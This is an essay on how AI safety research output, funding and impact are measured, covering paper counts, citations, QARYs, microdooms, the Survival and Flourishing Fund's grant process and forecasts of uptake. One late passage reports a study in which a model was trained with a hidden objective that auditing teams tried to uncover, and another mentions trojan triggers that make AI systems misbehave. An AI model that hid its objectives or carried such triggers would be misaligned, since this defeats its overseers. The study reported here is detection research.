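Researchers in AI ethics, who mostly study present harms such as discrimination, often disagree with safety researchers about priorities. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used co-authorship to study whether the two groups work together. They used keywords and an AI model to narrow 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 down to 6,442. They classed 2,874 of these as safety, 2,959 as ethics and only 609 as both. They excluded preprints because reviewers had not checked them and many would appear again as conference papers.

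Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written papers together, and found that 83.1% of the links joined people in the same category. This is good evidence of a divide, but the figure overstates how complete the divide is. They dropped everyone with a single paper, more than three-quarters of the authors, because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse. They classed 51% of the remaining authors as mixed, meaning that these people had used the vocabulary of both fields.

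Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied the texts instead. They took all 1,775 ethics papers from that field's two main conferences. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so they started from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed safety papers and added work from 35 prominent laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints, for a total of 1,780 papers up to July 2025. The two totals can't be used to compare the sizes of the fields, because a longer list of laboratories would have yielded more safety papers. The method also can't be used to find important but obscure groups, because they decided in advance whose work to collect.

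An AI model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and classed 95.4% as hardly engaging at all. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored a sample themselves and at first agreed with the model only moderately. Agreement was 0.48 for one measure and 0.38 for the other, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They then read the model's explanations where they disagreed and changed their own scores when persuaded, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. Two independent readers who never saw the model's explanations would have been a better test. The main finding probably doesn't depend on the accuracy of the model's scores, since 60% of the safety papers never mention AI ethics.

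### How fast has the field grown?

A dataset released in July 2026 covers AI safety papers, funding and organisations. It lists 323 dated events from 2005 to June 2026, such as grants and foundings, and comes with an arXiv search that counts each safety paper once. The search found 351 papers from 2021 and 3,813 from 2025.

Counts of conference papers show even faster growth. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that leading AI conferences accepted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, 38 times as many. The conferences also grew, so safety's share of papers rose less, about 13-fold, from 0.5% to 6.4%. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* finds that the yearly number of safety papers at the three biggest machine learning conferences rose more than a hundredfold from 2019 to 2026, starting from only nine.

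All of these counts rise sharply between 2023 and 2024, so the rise is unlikely to be an artefact of one search method. Some of it may reflect a change of vocabulary. After ChatGPT made safety a fashionable subject, researchers had a reason to describe as "safety" work they would earlier have called robustness or testing.

Specialist safety organisations account for a shrinking share of this output. A safety organisation or funder had supported five of the nine conference papers in 2019 (56%) and 150 of the 954 in 2026 (16%). A database built like the one from 2020, by asking known organisations for their papers, would now miss most of the field, although some of the other 804 papers might not meet that database's criterion for motive.

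### Counting organisations

The 2026 dataset records 24 new organisations in 2024, more than in any other year, and seven in 2025. Many were small specialists in interpretability or AI security. The dataset cautions that its event counts reflect how much was recorded rather than how much happened. Its search covered recent events in far more detail than older ones, which probably exaggerates the 2024 peak. The fall in 2025 is doubtful too, because outsiders may not notice a three-person group until it publishes something.

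The dataset has only three closures and eleven changes of focus for the whole period. The closures were FHI, OpenAI's Superalignment team and the FTX Future Fund. There must have been others, since small groups can run out of money without announcing it.

The count of eleven changes of focus is also too low. It includes three by MIRI, two by Open Philanthropy, and one each by OpenAI and the Center for Applied Rationality, which leaves four for all other organisations. But Redwood changed its main subject twice in its first three years, Conjecture replaced its agenda, Ought's staff moved to a company, and the British and American governments each gave their institute a new name and remit. The count also gives equal weight to very different changes. One of Open Philanthropy's two was its new name and reorganisation in 2025, which was much less drastic than MIRI's decision to put campaigning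 before research.

### Did interpretability receive only $1 million?

According to the dataset, interpretability received about $1 million in grants, although arXiv had 657 papers on it in 2025 alone. The author estimated how many papers each subject's grants would have paid for at the field's average grant funding per paper, and found that interpretability had 37 times that number.

This is true only of the very few grants that the dataset labels as interpretability. The dataset puts Open Philanthropy's grants to Redwood under AI control, starting with $9.4 million in 2021. But Redwood settled on control only in 2023, and had spent much of 2022 on interpretability. By Omega's figures, about $6.6 million of that year's grant paid for Redwood's own work. If half of that went to interpretability, the subject's total rises to about $4.3 million and the ratio falls from 37 to about 9. The mislabelled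 grants also make it look as if AI control was funded years before its papers appeared.

Other money for interpretability does not appear under that subject in the dataset. The dataset records the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $144 million as yearly totals, without dividing it by subject, and lists no research subject for a further $83.6 million. Venture capital is in a separate list, which includes $50 million for the interpretability company Goodfire. Most importantly, Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay for their own interpretability teams without grants, so the subject's output includes papers from teams whose salaries and computers are not counted in its cost.

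The claim could mislead a donor into thinking that interpretability received very little money. It may still deserve more, but nobody can tell from a ratio that leaves out most of the spending.

### What citations reward

Unlike a count of papers, citations seem to indicate that somebody found the work useful. In the study by Strauss and colleagues, the companies' papers averaged 78 citations each and the universities' averaged 22. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the universities.

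Such averages depend heavily on a few papers. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seemed to omit OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had 13,000 citations. They counted 17,709 citations for all of OpenAI's work on generative AI, so including this paper would have raised the total by 73%.

The omitted paper applied learning from human feedback to OpenAI's language models, so people who wanted to build better products had as much reason to cite it as people who worried about losing control of AI. Researchers also cite a test or dataset whenever they use it, so citation counts favour tools over arguments. A subject with thousands of researchers produces more citations than one with 20, however important the smaller subject is. The compilers of the 2020 database thought citations showed at best how much people discussed a paper, and compared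 them to the popularity of topics on Twitter.

Much of what safety organisations produce has no chance of being cited often. AISI's account of its own failed test, for example, is more likely to change how other testers work than to be cited in their papers. MIRI's undisclosed research received no citations, and would have received none even if it had succeeded. New papers are also at a disadvantage, because citations take years to build up. Roytburg and Miller chose not to count citations, partly because citation counts are a noisy measure of how other researchers responded to a paper.

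Citations are still somewhat useful in narrow comparisons. If two groups published interpretability papers at the same conference in 2023 and only one group's papers were cited outside its own circle, a donor learns something about uptake. The donor would still have to read some of the citing papers to see whether they used the method or only mentioned it. Some cost-effectiveness models use citations as an input, so they have all of these problems too.

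### When AI writes the papers

Paper counts once gave a rough idea of effort, because a paper usually took several people months to write. AI systems can now do much of that work, and in some subjects nearly all of it. A group that goes from five papers a year to 50 may have made ten times as many discoveries, or it may have split the same discoveries across more papers because each one took so little work to write.

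Peer review will not necessarily limit the increase. The three biggest machine learning conferences kept accepting between 20% and 30% of all submissions while the number of safety papers at them rose sharply. If AI doubles the number of submissions and the acceptance rate stays the same, the number of accepted papers will also double, regardless of their quality.

Measuring safety's share of all papers probably won't solve this, because AI is unlikely to speed up every subject equally. *Whose Safety?* finds that safety papers rely mostly on standard tests and the inner workings of models, and rarely on evidence from people, audits or systems in use. An AI agent can run a standard test and write up the results overnight, but it can't so easily interview hospital staff or get permission to inspect a company's unreleased model. Safety's share could therefore rise because its experiments are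 easier to automate. Within safety, paper counts would favour groups that test public models over groups like METR that have to negotiate for access.

Fractional counting doesn't help, because it divides the credit for each paper regardless of how much work the paper took. It may even credit the wrong organisation. If a student at a university uses a company's model to design the experiments, write the code and draft the text, the university gets all the credit.

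Citations also become easier to inflate, because a program that writes papers writes their reference lists too. Researchers who count papers increasingly use AI to decide which ones concern safety, usually from the title and abstract, so a paper may be counted before anyone has read it. Most of these counts stop in 2025 or earlier. Anyone who extends them will need to check a sample of the newer papers by hand and look for evidence that someone used the results.

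## Estimating what an organisation's research achieves, 2021 to 2026

Since 2021, several people have tried to quantify how much an organisation's research improves AI safety, which donors can't tell from the number of papers it publishes. Some estimate how much useful research a programme adds, or how much one more researcher lowers the chance of extinction. Others forecast whether anyone will use a project's results.

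### Sempere's unanswered questions

Sempere (2021), in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, examined organisations that focus on humanity's long-term future, leaving out most of those Larks had already reviewed. For each one, he listed the questions one would need to answer to estimate its impact and gave tentative answers. He did not produce figures that could rank the organisations, which would have required resolving the remaining uncertainties and converting every answer to a common unit.

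He came closest with LessWrong. He assumed that 100 votes on posts represent about two weeks of a researcher's work. Readers cast about 40,000 votes in 2020, which he converted to 17 years of research. The site had about six staff, so each seemed to bring about nearly three years of research in one year. But MIRI's employees wrote around a quarter of the most popular posts, and they could have published elsewhere. If three-quarters of the research would have appeared somewhere anyway, the site added only about four years of it, less than its staff's own working time.

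Other verdicts relied more on taste or reputation. Sempere skimmed the past work of the researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and judged that about five did work he valued and about 14 did not, with another four he was unsure about. Commenters called this "almost unfairly subjective", and he passed their complaint on to his readers. FHI was too large for him to evaluate quickly, so he relied mostly on its status, which he considered a lagging indicator of impact. That status did not yet reflect Oxford's freeze on FHI's hiring and fundraising, imposed the year before.

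He read the testimony that staff of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had given to Congress. He found it thoughtful but could not tell whether it had changed any policy, so he largely deferred to Open Philanthropy, which had given the centre $55 million in 2019 and another $8 million in 2021. Donors who trust Open Philanthropy can reasonably do the same, but this doesn't help anyone who wants to check its judgement.

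The most detailed model Sempere examined came from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to produce food after a nuclear war. The alliance was about 95% confident that an extra donation to its work would do more good than one to AI safety. When Sempere put his own estimates into the model, he got about 50%. He still thought the work worthwhile, but no longer trusted the 95%. He could see exactly which of the alliance's assumptions he rejected, which is a good argument for publishing such models.

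Sempere was also unusually open about his own mistakes. He reported making two significant errors and about six minor ones in an earlier review of 24 grants, and significant errors about at least three of the posts in a review of ten forum posts.

### Quality-adjusted research years

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, wanted to compare ways of bringing people into safety research. In 2023 it published models that measure the benefit in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of research (50 weeks of 40 hours) done now by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning field, at the peak of his or her productivity. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means protecting AI systems from inputs designed to fool them. For each participant in a programme, the Center calculates

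QARYs = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) r(t) p(t) d(t) q(t) dt

Here s is the value of an hour of this kind of researcher's work compared with a research scientist's, and a is the person's ability compared with the average. The integral covers the 60 years after the programme starts. In year t, h is the amount of research the person does, r is its relevance, p is the person's productivity compared with their peak, d is the discount for work done later, and q is the chance that the person still works in AI. The programme's benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

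In the Center's simplest example, a $100,000 programme raises the relevance of 100 researchers' work from 0 to 0.01. The researchers work at full productivity for 60 years, and later work counts as much as earlier work. Each researcher therefore adds 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs, so the programme adds 60 QARYs, or 600 per $1 million.

The real estimates require many more guesses. For example, the Center counts a professor as ten research scientists and a doctoral student or engineer as a tenth of a research scientist, and it values research 20% less for each year's delay. It applied the model to three events for people already in machine learning: a social and a workshop at the NeurIPS conference, and a prize competition on trojans, which are hidden triggers that make an AI system misbehave.

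| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million | After a tenfold change in one assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 | 2,900, if it influenced people a tenth as much |
| Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 | 3,300 (no change made) |
| Trojan prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 | 3,900, if trojans matter ten times as much |

The social did so well because it cost about $15 per person and attracted many professors. By the same method, paying an exceptional scientist $500,000 to study trojans for a year yields 84 QARYs. The Center assumed that the scientist had ten times the average ability and did work ten times as relevant, which gives 100, then reduced this slightly to account for time and productivity. The $5,200 social appears to produce almost twice as many QARYs as the scientist. One reader examined the code and found that the social was assumed to make its guests'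 later research about 25% more relevant, worth roughly half a QARY per guest, and was surprised that a social could have such a large effect.

Modest changes to the assumptions alter the ranking, as the last column of the table shows. If the social had a tenth of the assumed effect, it would drop just below the workshop. The Center treats trojans as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, but if they were 100 times as relevant, the prize would overtake the workshop. Both changes together would reverse the original order. These changes are not extreme, since the Center thought that two plausible views of relevance could produce results that differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

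The Center's own staff and people who run such programmes supplied the model's inputs, mostly after "a short moment of thought". The Center was also rating some of its own work, though it can't have designed the model simply to make itself look good, because it gave its discontinued summer course only 19 QARYs per $1 million.

Opinions about when research is most valuable make little difference to comparisons among these three events, but a lot to comparisons between students and established researchers. With the Center's 20% annual discount, a year of research today is worth six years of research done eight years from now, roughly when a third-year undergraduate might finish a doctorate. Someone who expected research to become 20% more valuable every year, because there will be better models to study, would consider a year of research today worth less than three months of research done eight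 years from now.

A donor can use QARYs to compare training programmes, but they measure research effort rather than results. Two equally able teams working on the same problem receive the same number of QARYs even if one solves it and the other finds nothing. Anyone who rated MIRI's undisclosed research as highly relevant would have given it an excellent score until MIRI announced that the research had largely failed. The model also does not count the work of politicians or lobbyists.

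### Microdooms

Other estimates are of how much research reduces existential risk. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, so lowering the risk from 20% to 19% averts 10,000 microdooms. One set of models, which their creator called extremely naive, estimates how many microdooms an additional safety researcher averts.

In one version, a workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, and the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of people. If 350 people already work in the field, the next one contributes

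0.20 × (ln 351 − ln 350) / ln 100,000 ≈ 0.00005

or about 50 microdooms. If there are already 3,500, the next person contributes only five.

Another version assumes that the 350 people have together lowered the risk by ten percentage points, or 100,000 microdooms, an average of 286 each. It also assumes that a tenth of the people do nine-tenths of the good, so the median researcher averts only 31. The average is the assumed total divided by 350, so if the field has lowered the risk by a tenth of a percentage point instead, the average is about three. The calculation gives no reason to prefer either figure.

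These figures can make safety research look extremely cost-effective. Averting one microdoom saves, on average, 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. GiveWell's best charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so they would need $40 million to save as many. Karnofsky had objected to this kind of reasoning in 2011. He argued that donors should not take an estimate literally when most of its inputs are guesses. They should combine it with what they already believe about how much good charities usually do, and give the estimate less weight the less certain it is.

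Suppose a donor expects a typical project to be worth 1 unit, and a model estimates that a new one is worth 100. If the two estimates are equally uncertain on a logarithmic scale, the best guess is halfway between them on that scale, at 10. If the model is three times as uncertain, its estimate gets a tenth of the weight and the best guess falls to about 1.6. The donor still has to decide how uncertain the model is, but combining the two estimates is much better than either believing the 100 or ignoring it.

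Microdooms have the advantage that two people can use them to compare projects without agreeing on whether the future will contain 10²⁰ people or 10⁴⁰. They still need to agree on how long the danger will last. A project that makes the next five years safer removes much of the total risk if the danger then passes, but very little if it lasts 500 years.

### Can AI safety have a GiveWell?

In July 2023 Eevee complained in *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* that donors had nothing like GiveWell for long-term causes and had to rely on funds that in effect told them "just trust us". Two years later people were asking the same question about AI safety. One person replied that nobody could show, with anything near GiveWell's rigour, that giving $10 million to a particular organisation would cut the risk of extinction by some fraction of a percent. They said that a very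 rough estimate was possible, but that readers would dispute the inputs and different inputs would give wildly different results. They still thought that people should make more such estimates.

Longview advises donors who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, using cost-effectiveness estimates among other evidence. But when *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* examined how much of Longview's reasoning was public, Longview had publicly featured only three of its AI grants.

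That post came out of a week-long attempt at Manifund to evaluate the field. It sorts organisations by theory of change, the steps by which each expects to reduce the risk, because dividing them into "technical" and "governance" did not seem useful. "Guarding" organisations try to ensure that companies build or release a model only when it is safe, whether by testing models or campaigning for a pause. "Robustness" organisations try to make AI systems safer, for example through AI control. "Facilitating" covers other work that helps. The post also separates work on superintelligent systems from work on present ones.

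This puts a testing laboratory in the same group as a protest movement, an odd but sensible pairing because both depend on somebody being willing to stop an unsafe model. A donor should favour guarding if they think companies will solve the technical problems once they have to, and robustness if they expect rules to be weak or fear that politicians will abandon them. The two approaches also support each other, since a delay gives technical researchers more time and their methods may help a model pass its tests. Some organisations do not fit neatly into one group, and Russell's centre at Berkeley plausibly belongs in all of them.

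Manifund's attempt produced no ranking, but it did identify a worry that keeps donors away from smaller groups, which is that large funders may have already turned a project down for good reasons they can't publish. The post offers one encouraging counterexample, in which Manifund gave the research group Timaeus its first money several months before Open Philanthropy supported it. The post also proposed letting experts react to a proposal anonymously with labels such as "Right idea, wrong team". This would take little effort and might be more informative to a donor than an elaborate model, though a rival could abuse it.

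*Shallow review of cost-effectivness of technical AI safety orgs*, a proposal by Kniejski, asked Manifund's donors for between $500 and $3,000 to fund a more quantitative comparison. Kniejski planned to collect data on papers, citations, grants and numbers of trainees, and to compare organisations only with others of the same type. He intended to measure research by citations, despite the problems with citation counts, and did not know what to use for governance. Manifund's Austin Chen made a small donation but doubted that cost-effectiveness was a good measure for research. He suggested first trying the method in public on one or two organisations. Kniejski eventually declined the money, partly because his reading had convinced him that "no one knows what to do" in technical research.

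### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund combines opinions

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks several people how valuable they think each grant would be and uses a computer to combine their answers. It does not try to calculate impact. In each round, four to twelve judges, whom it calls Recommenders, read the applications, according to the fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* (the "S" stands for "simulation").

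For every applicant, each Recommender enters a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do given what the applicant would already have. The program then simulates the Recommenders taking turns to give money away, each choosing whatever they value most at that point. The Recommenders discuss the results, vote on which applications to talk about next, and revise their curves. The funder, usually Jaan Tallinn, enters similar curves for how much money to entrust to each Recommender, and can adjust the final amounts (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

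A small example shows why the turns matter. Ana and Ben are judging three groups and each can give away $100,000 at a time.

| Value of each $100,000 | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X, first grant | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Group X, second grant | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Group Y, first grant | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Group Y, second grant | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Group Z, first grant | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Group Z, second grant | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

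Ana gives her first $100,000 to X and Ben gives his to Z. Group Y has received nothing so far, although it has the highest average. On her second turn Ana funds Y, because more money for X is now worth only 3 to her. Ben wanted to fund Y too, but after Ana's grant a second one is worth only 2, so he gives Z another $100,000. A committee that used the averages would have funded Y first and given it twice as much of the $400,000 as either X or Z.

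The Survival and Flourishing Fund prefers projects that excite at least one Recommender to projects that everybody finds acceptable. This suits research in which a few successes may matter more than everything else, but it makes an applicant's chances depend heavily on who the Recommenders are. In 2025 the fund softened this by adding a simulated Recommender that used the average of everybody's curves. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists recommendations worth $34.33 million from this average and from three groups of human Recommenders.

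| Source of the recommendation, 2025 | MIRI | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track (six Recommenders) | $46,000 | $63,000 |
| Freedom Track (three Recommenders) | $1,561,000 | $10,000 |
| Fairness Track (three Recommenders) | $0 | $170,000 |
| Average of all Recommenders | $0 | $676,000 |
| Total | $1,607,000 | $919,000 |

MIRI would have received almost nothing without the Freedom Track, while most of FAR.AI's recommendation came from the average. A donor who saw only the totals would miss that MIRI had a few strong supporters and FAR.AI had broad, milder approval, though neither pattern proves that one organisation is better. The Freedom Track's three Recommenders directed about $14 million in all, several times what the fund had expected, and the Fairness Track's three directed $1.8 million.

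Because the Recommenders had entered whole curves, the fund could also calculate where more money would have gone, and it published the results for other donors. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), METR would have received $220,000 of an extra $5 million and $1.21 million of an extra $15 million. These figures directly estimate the effect of an additional donation, which donors can only roughly infer from yearly tables of budgets and reserves.

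They are still estimates by busy people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund told prospective judges in 2026 that Recommenders need only skim each eligible application. The fund also says that it does not generally follow what grantees do afterwards, and that it gives no feedback to applicants it turns down. Skimming is understandable, but not following up on grants wastes an opportunity. The fund has years of numerical predictions from named and unnamed judges, and it can't learn which of them to trust without a record of what happened next.

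### Forecasting whether anyone will use the work

In August 2026 FutureSearch, a company that sells an AI forecasting tool, published predictions about 18 AI safety proposals that were looking for money. The employee who presented them disclosed working for the company, which has an interest in donors finding the predictions useful. The company thought impact was too difficult to measure, so it forecast uptake instead. For each proposal, the tool estimated the chance that somebody outside the project would take a costly and publicly documented action that relied on the project's new work by the end of 2028. Passing citations did not count.

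The tool made this estimate for no grant, a partial grant and the full amount requested. It compared the three because the donor needs to know what the money would change, and a decision to give is itself evidence that a project is good. "No grant" means only that this donor gives nothing. Other funders may still give, and FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* describes the tool as allowing for how they might react.

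Three of the proposals show that much depends on how a donor interprets the results. They concern ControlAI, a campaign group; AI Safety Camp, which helps newcomers carry out research projects; and Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems.

| Proposal and outcome | No grant | Full grant | Amount | Points gained | Points per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI: 250 parliamentarians in the G7 outside the US back its statements | 39% | 70% | $1,000,000 | 31 | 3.1 |
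| AI Safety Camp: safety groups adopt two of its outputs | 16% | 26% | $50,000 | 10 | 20 |
| Transluce: two leading AI companies or government institutes document its tools in official tests | 21% | 31% | $1,960,000 | 10 | 0.5 |

ControlAI gains the most percentage points. AI Safety Camp gains a third as many for a twentieth of the money, so it ranks first per dollar by a wide margin, and Transluce ranks last. ControlAI would look better per dollar with a smaller grant, because the tool estimates that its first $250,000 would add 15 points, or six per $100,000.

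The three outcomes differ greatly in value, so even the last column does not rank the organisations by good done per dollar. The thresholds are also somewhat arbitrary, and ControlAI's gain would be different if it needed 200 parliamentarians or 400. Full funding raises the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's chance of success by only three points, partly because the tool already puts that chance at 78% without the grant.

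Transluce's low score is especially misleading. FutureSearch explains that many AI companies and institutes already use Transluce's tools privately, but that getting two of them to name it in an official report is difficult. The forecast may therefore be right about public records but a poor measure of how much Transluce's work is used. The forecasting tool read an average of 39 web pages for each proposal and contacted none of the applicants, so it could not find private uses that nobody had mentioned online.

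Unlike estimates in microdooms, these predictions will eventually prove right or wrong. Together, they imply about six successes among the 18 projects if this donor funds none of them and 8.5 if the donor pays the full $15.8 million, or about $6 million for each additional success. By 2029 anyone will be able to compare the forecasts with what happened, but only for the level of funding each project actually received. To test the claimed effect of the grants, a funder would have to choose at random which projects to support. Reliably detecting a difference of this size would take roughly 180 projects with grants and 180 without, far more than any one funder in the field is likely to include in an experiment.

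### Who does the judging?

The more a method relies on judgement, the more it matters who is judging. In 2025 the director of the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund, looked up the careers of the grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. None seemed to have worked as a grantmaker outside effective altruism. A few had worked for ordinary nonprofits, and one had spent a decade raising money for them. Online profiles can leave out experience, but the director sent the five funders a draft and received no correction that changed the main finding.

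The director's more practical complaint was that these funders do not score applications against written criteria. In an earlier job, the director had helped about 30 American counties award money for homelessness services. A programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to three for getting its clients health insurance. Applicants knew the rules in advance and could see everyone's scores afterwards. By contrast, the director told *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* that it was unclear "what criteria or measurement system" Open Philanthropy was using. If expectations had been clear in 2023, the Center for AI Policy might have changed its plans or refused the money it was offered.

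The critic had a grievance, and the comparison with housing homeless people is less helpful than it looks. Officials can count apartments, and an apartment is what a homeless person needs. The equivalent for a lobbying group might be meetings with legislators, which the group could easily multiply without making anybody safer. The director conceded that there is very little evidence of which AI policy grants have worked. That weakens the case for relying on a points system, and the director wanted funders to remain free to overrule the scores. Funders could still publish what they are looking for and explain any exceptions. This would take little effort and would let outsiders notice when a funder's decisions did not match its stated aims.

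Inexperience in other fields is one problem, and another is that people with experience in AI safety usually have conflicts of interest. Ryan Kidd offered to help fund Kniejski's project from a budget that Manifund had given him to distribute. He runs the training programme MATS, sits on another organisation's board and advises several more, all of which Kniejski might have judged. Kidd disclosed this, offered only part of the money and asked Kniejski to publish his data so that others could find discrepancies. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, MIRI's Bourgon and Soares were two of the six Main Track Recommenders in 2025, and MIRI applied in that round. Nearly all of MIRI's recommendation came from another track, so there is no sign that they influenced the result in its favour.

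An evaluator with no ties to the field would avoid these conflicts but might lack the knowledge to do the job. Chen worried that Kniejski lacked it, and Sempere admitted he did not understand the Center on Long-Term Risk well enough to assess it fairly. Publishing the reasons for an evaluation is probably a better safeguard than looking for an evaluator with no connections.

### Has the research reduced the risk?

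In 2026 a former journalist who now works for Coefficient Giving wrote that he had been wrong to dismiss worries about AI in 2015. This set off an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether the people who had been right about AI's importance had also made AI safer.

A sceptic accepted that MIRI and Redwood had predicted AI's progress well but could not name a breakthrough by either. The sceptic argued that companies would have studied interpretability and ways to catch misbehaving models anyway, because they want products that behave reliably, and that films such as *The Terminator* had long made the idea of dangerous AI familiar. One supporter replied by citing achievements such as better-staffed government institutes, independent testing by groups such as METR, and training programmes that brought talented people into the field. The supporter argued that even if some of this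 would have happened eventually, having it sooner was useful.

Another reader pointed out that the list did not address the sceptic's doubt that these things reduce the risk, because the supporter had mostly shown that they exist. The supporter's best response was that AI has not yet been powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe, so nobody can have prevented one. That is a good reason to look at intermediate results, but it doesn't make them better evidence of lower risk.

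Some evidence goes against the claim that commercial pressure would have been enough. One participant counted recent citations of interpretability papers and found Anthropic and Google DeepMind well ahead of OpenAI, with other companies much further behind. All of these companies sell AI models, so the gap should be smaller if customer demand explained the research. The comparison covers only a few companies, which also differ in size and in how much they publish.

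The participants also disagreed about whether interpretability works. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The sceptic compared this to killing cancer cells in a dish. The comparison seems about right, because the experiment shows only that researchers can sometimes find a planted objective when they have access that outside testers often lack.

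A more serious objection was that early worriers about AI may have helped start the race between companies by introducing DeepMind's founders to useful people, encouraging the creation of OpenAI and convincing ambitious people that the technology would be immensely important. The person who raised it still thought the field had probably done some good. Microdoom estimates usually omit this possibility. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the 350 researchers in the earlier example together lowered the risk by ten percentage points and a 40% chance that they raised it by ten. Their average contribution falls from 286 microdooms to 57, and at even odds it is zero.

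This would be a severe criticism of the past, but it is much less relevant to the next grant. OpenAI and the other companies already exist, so a donation to METR today can't help found them.
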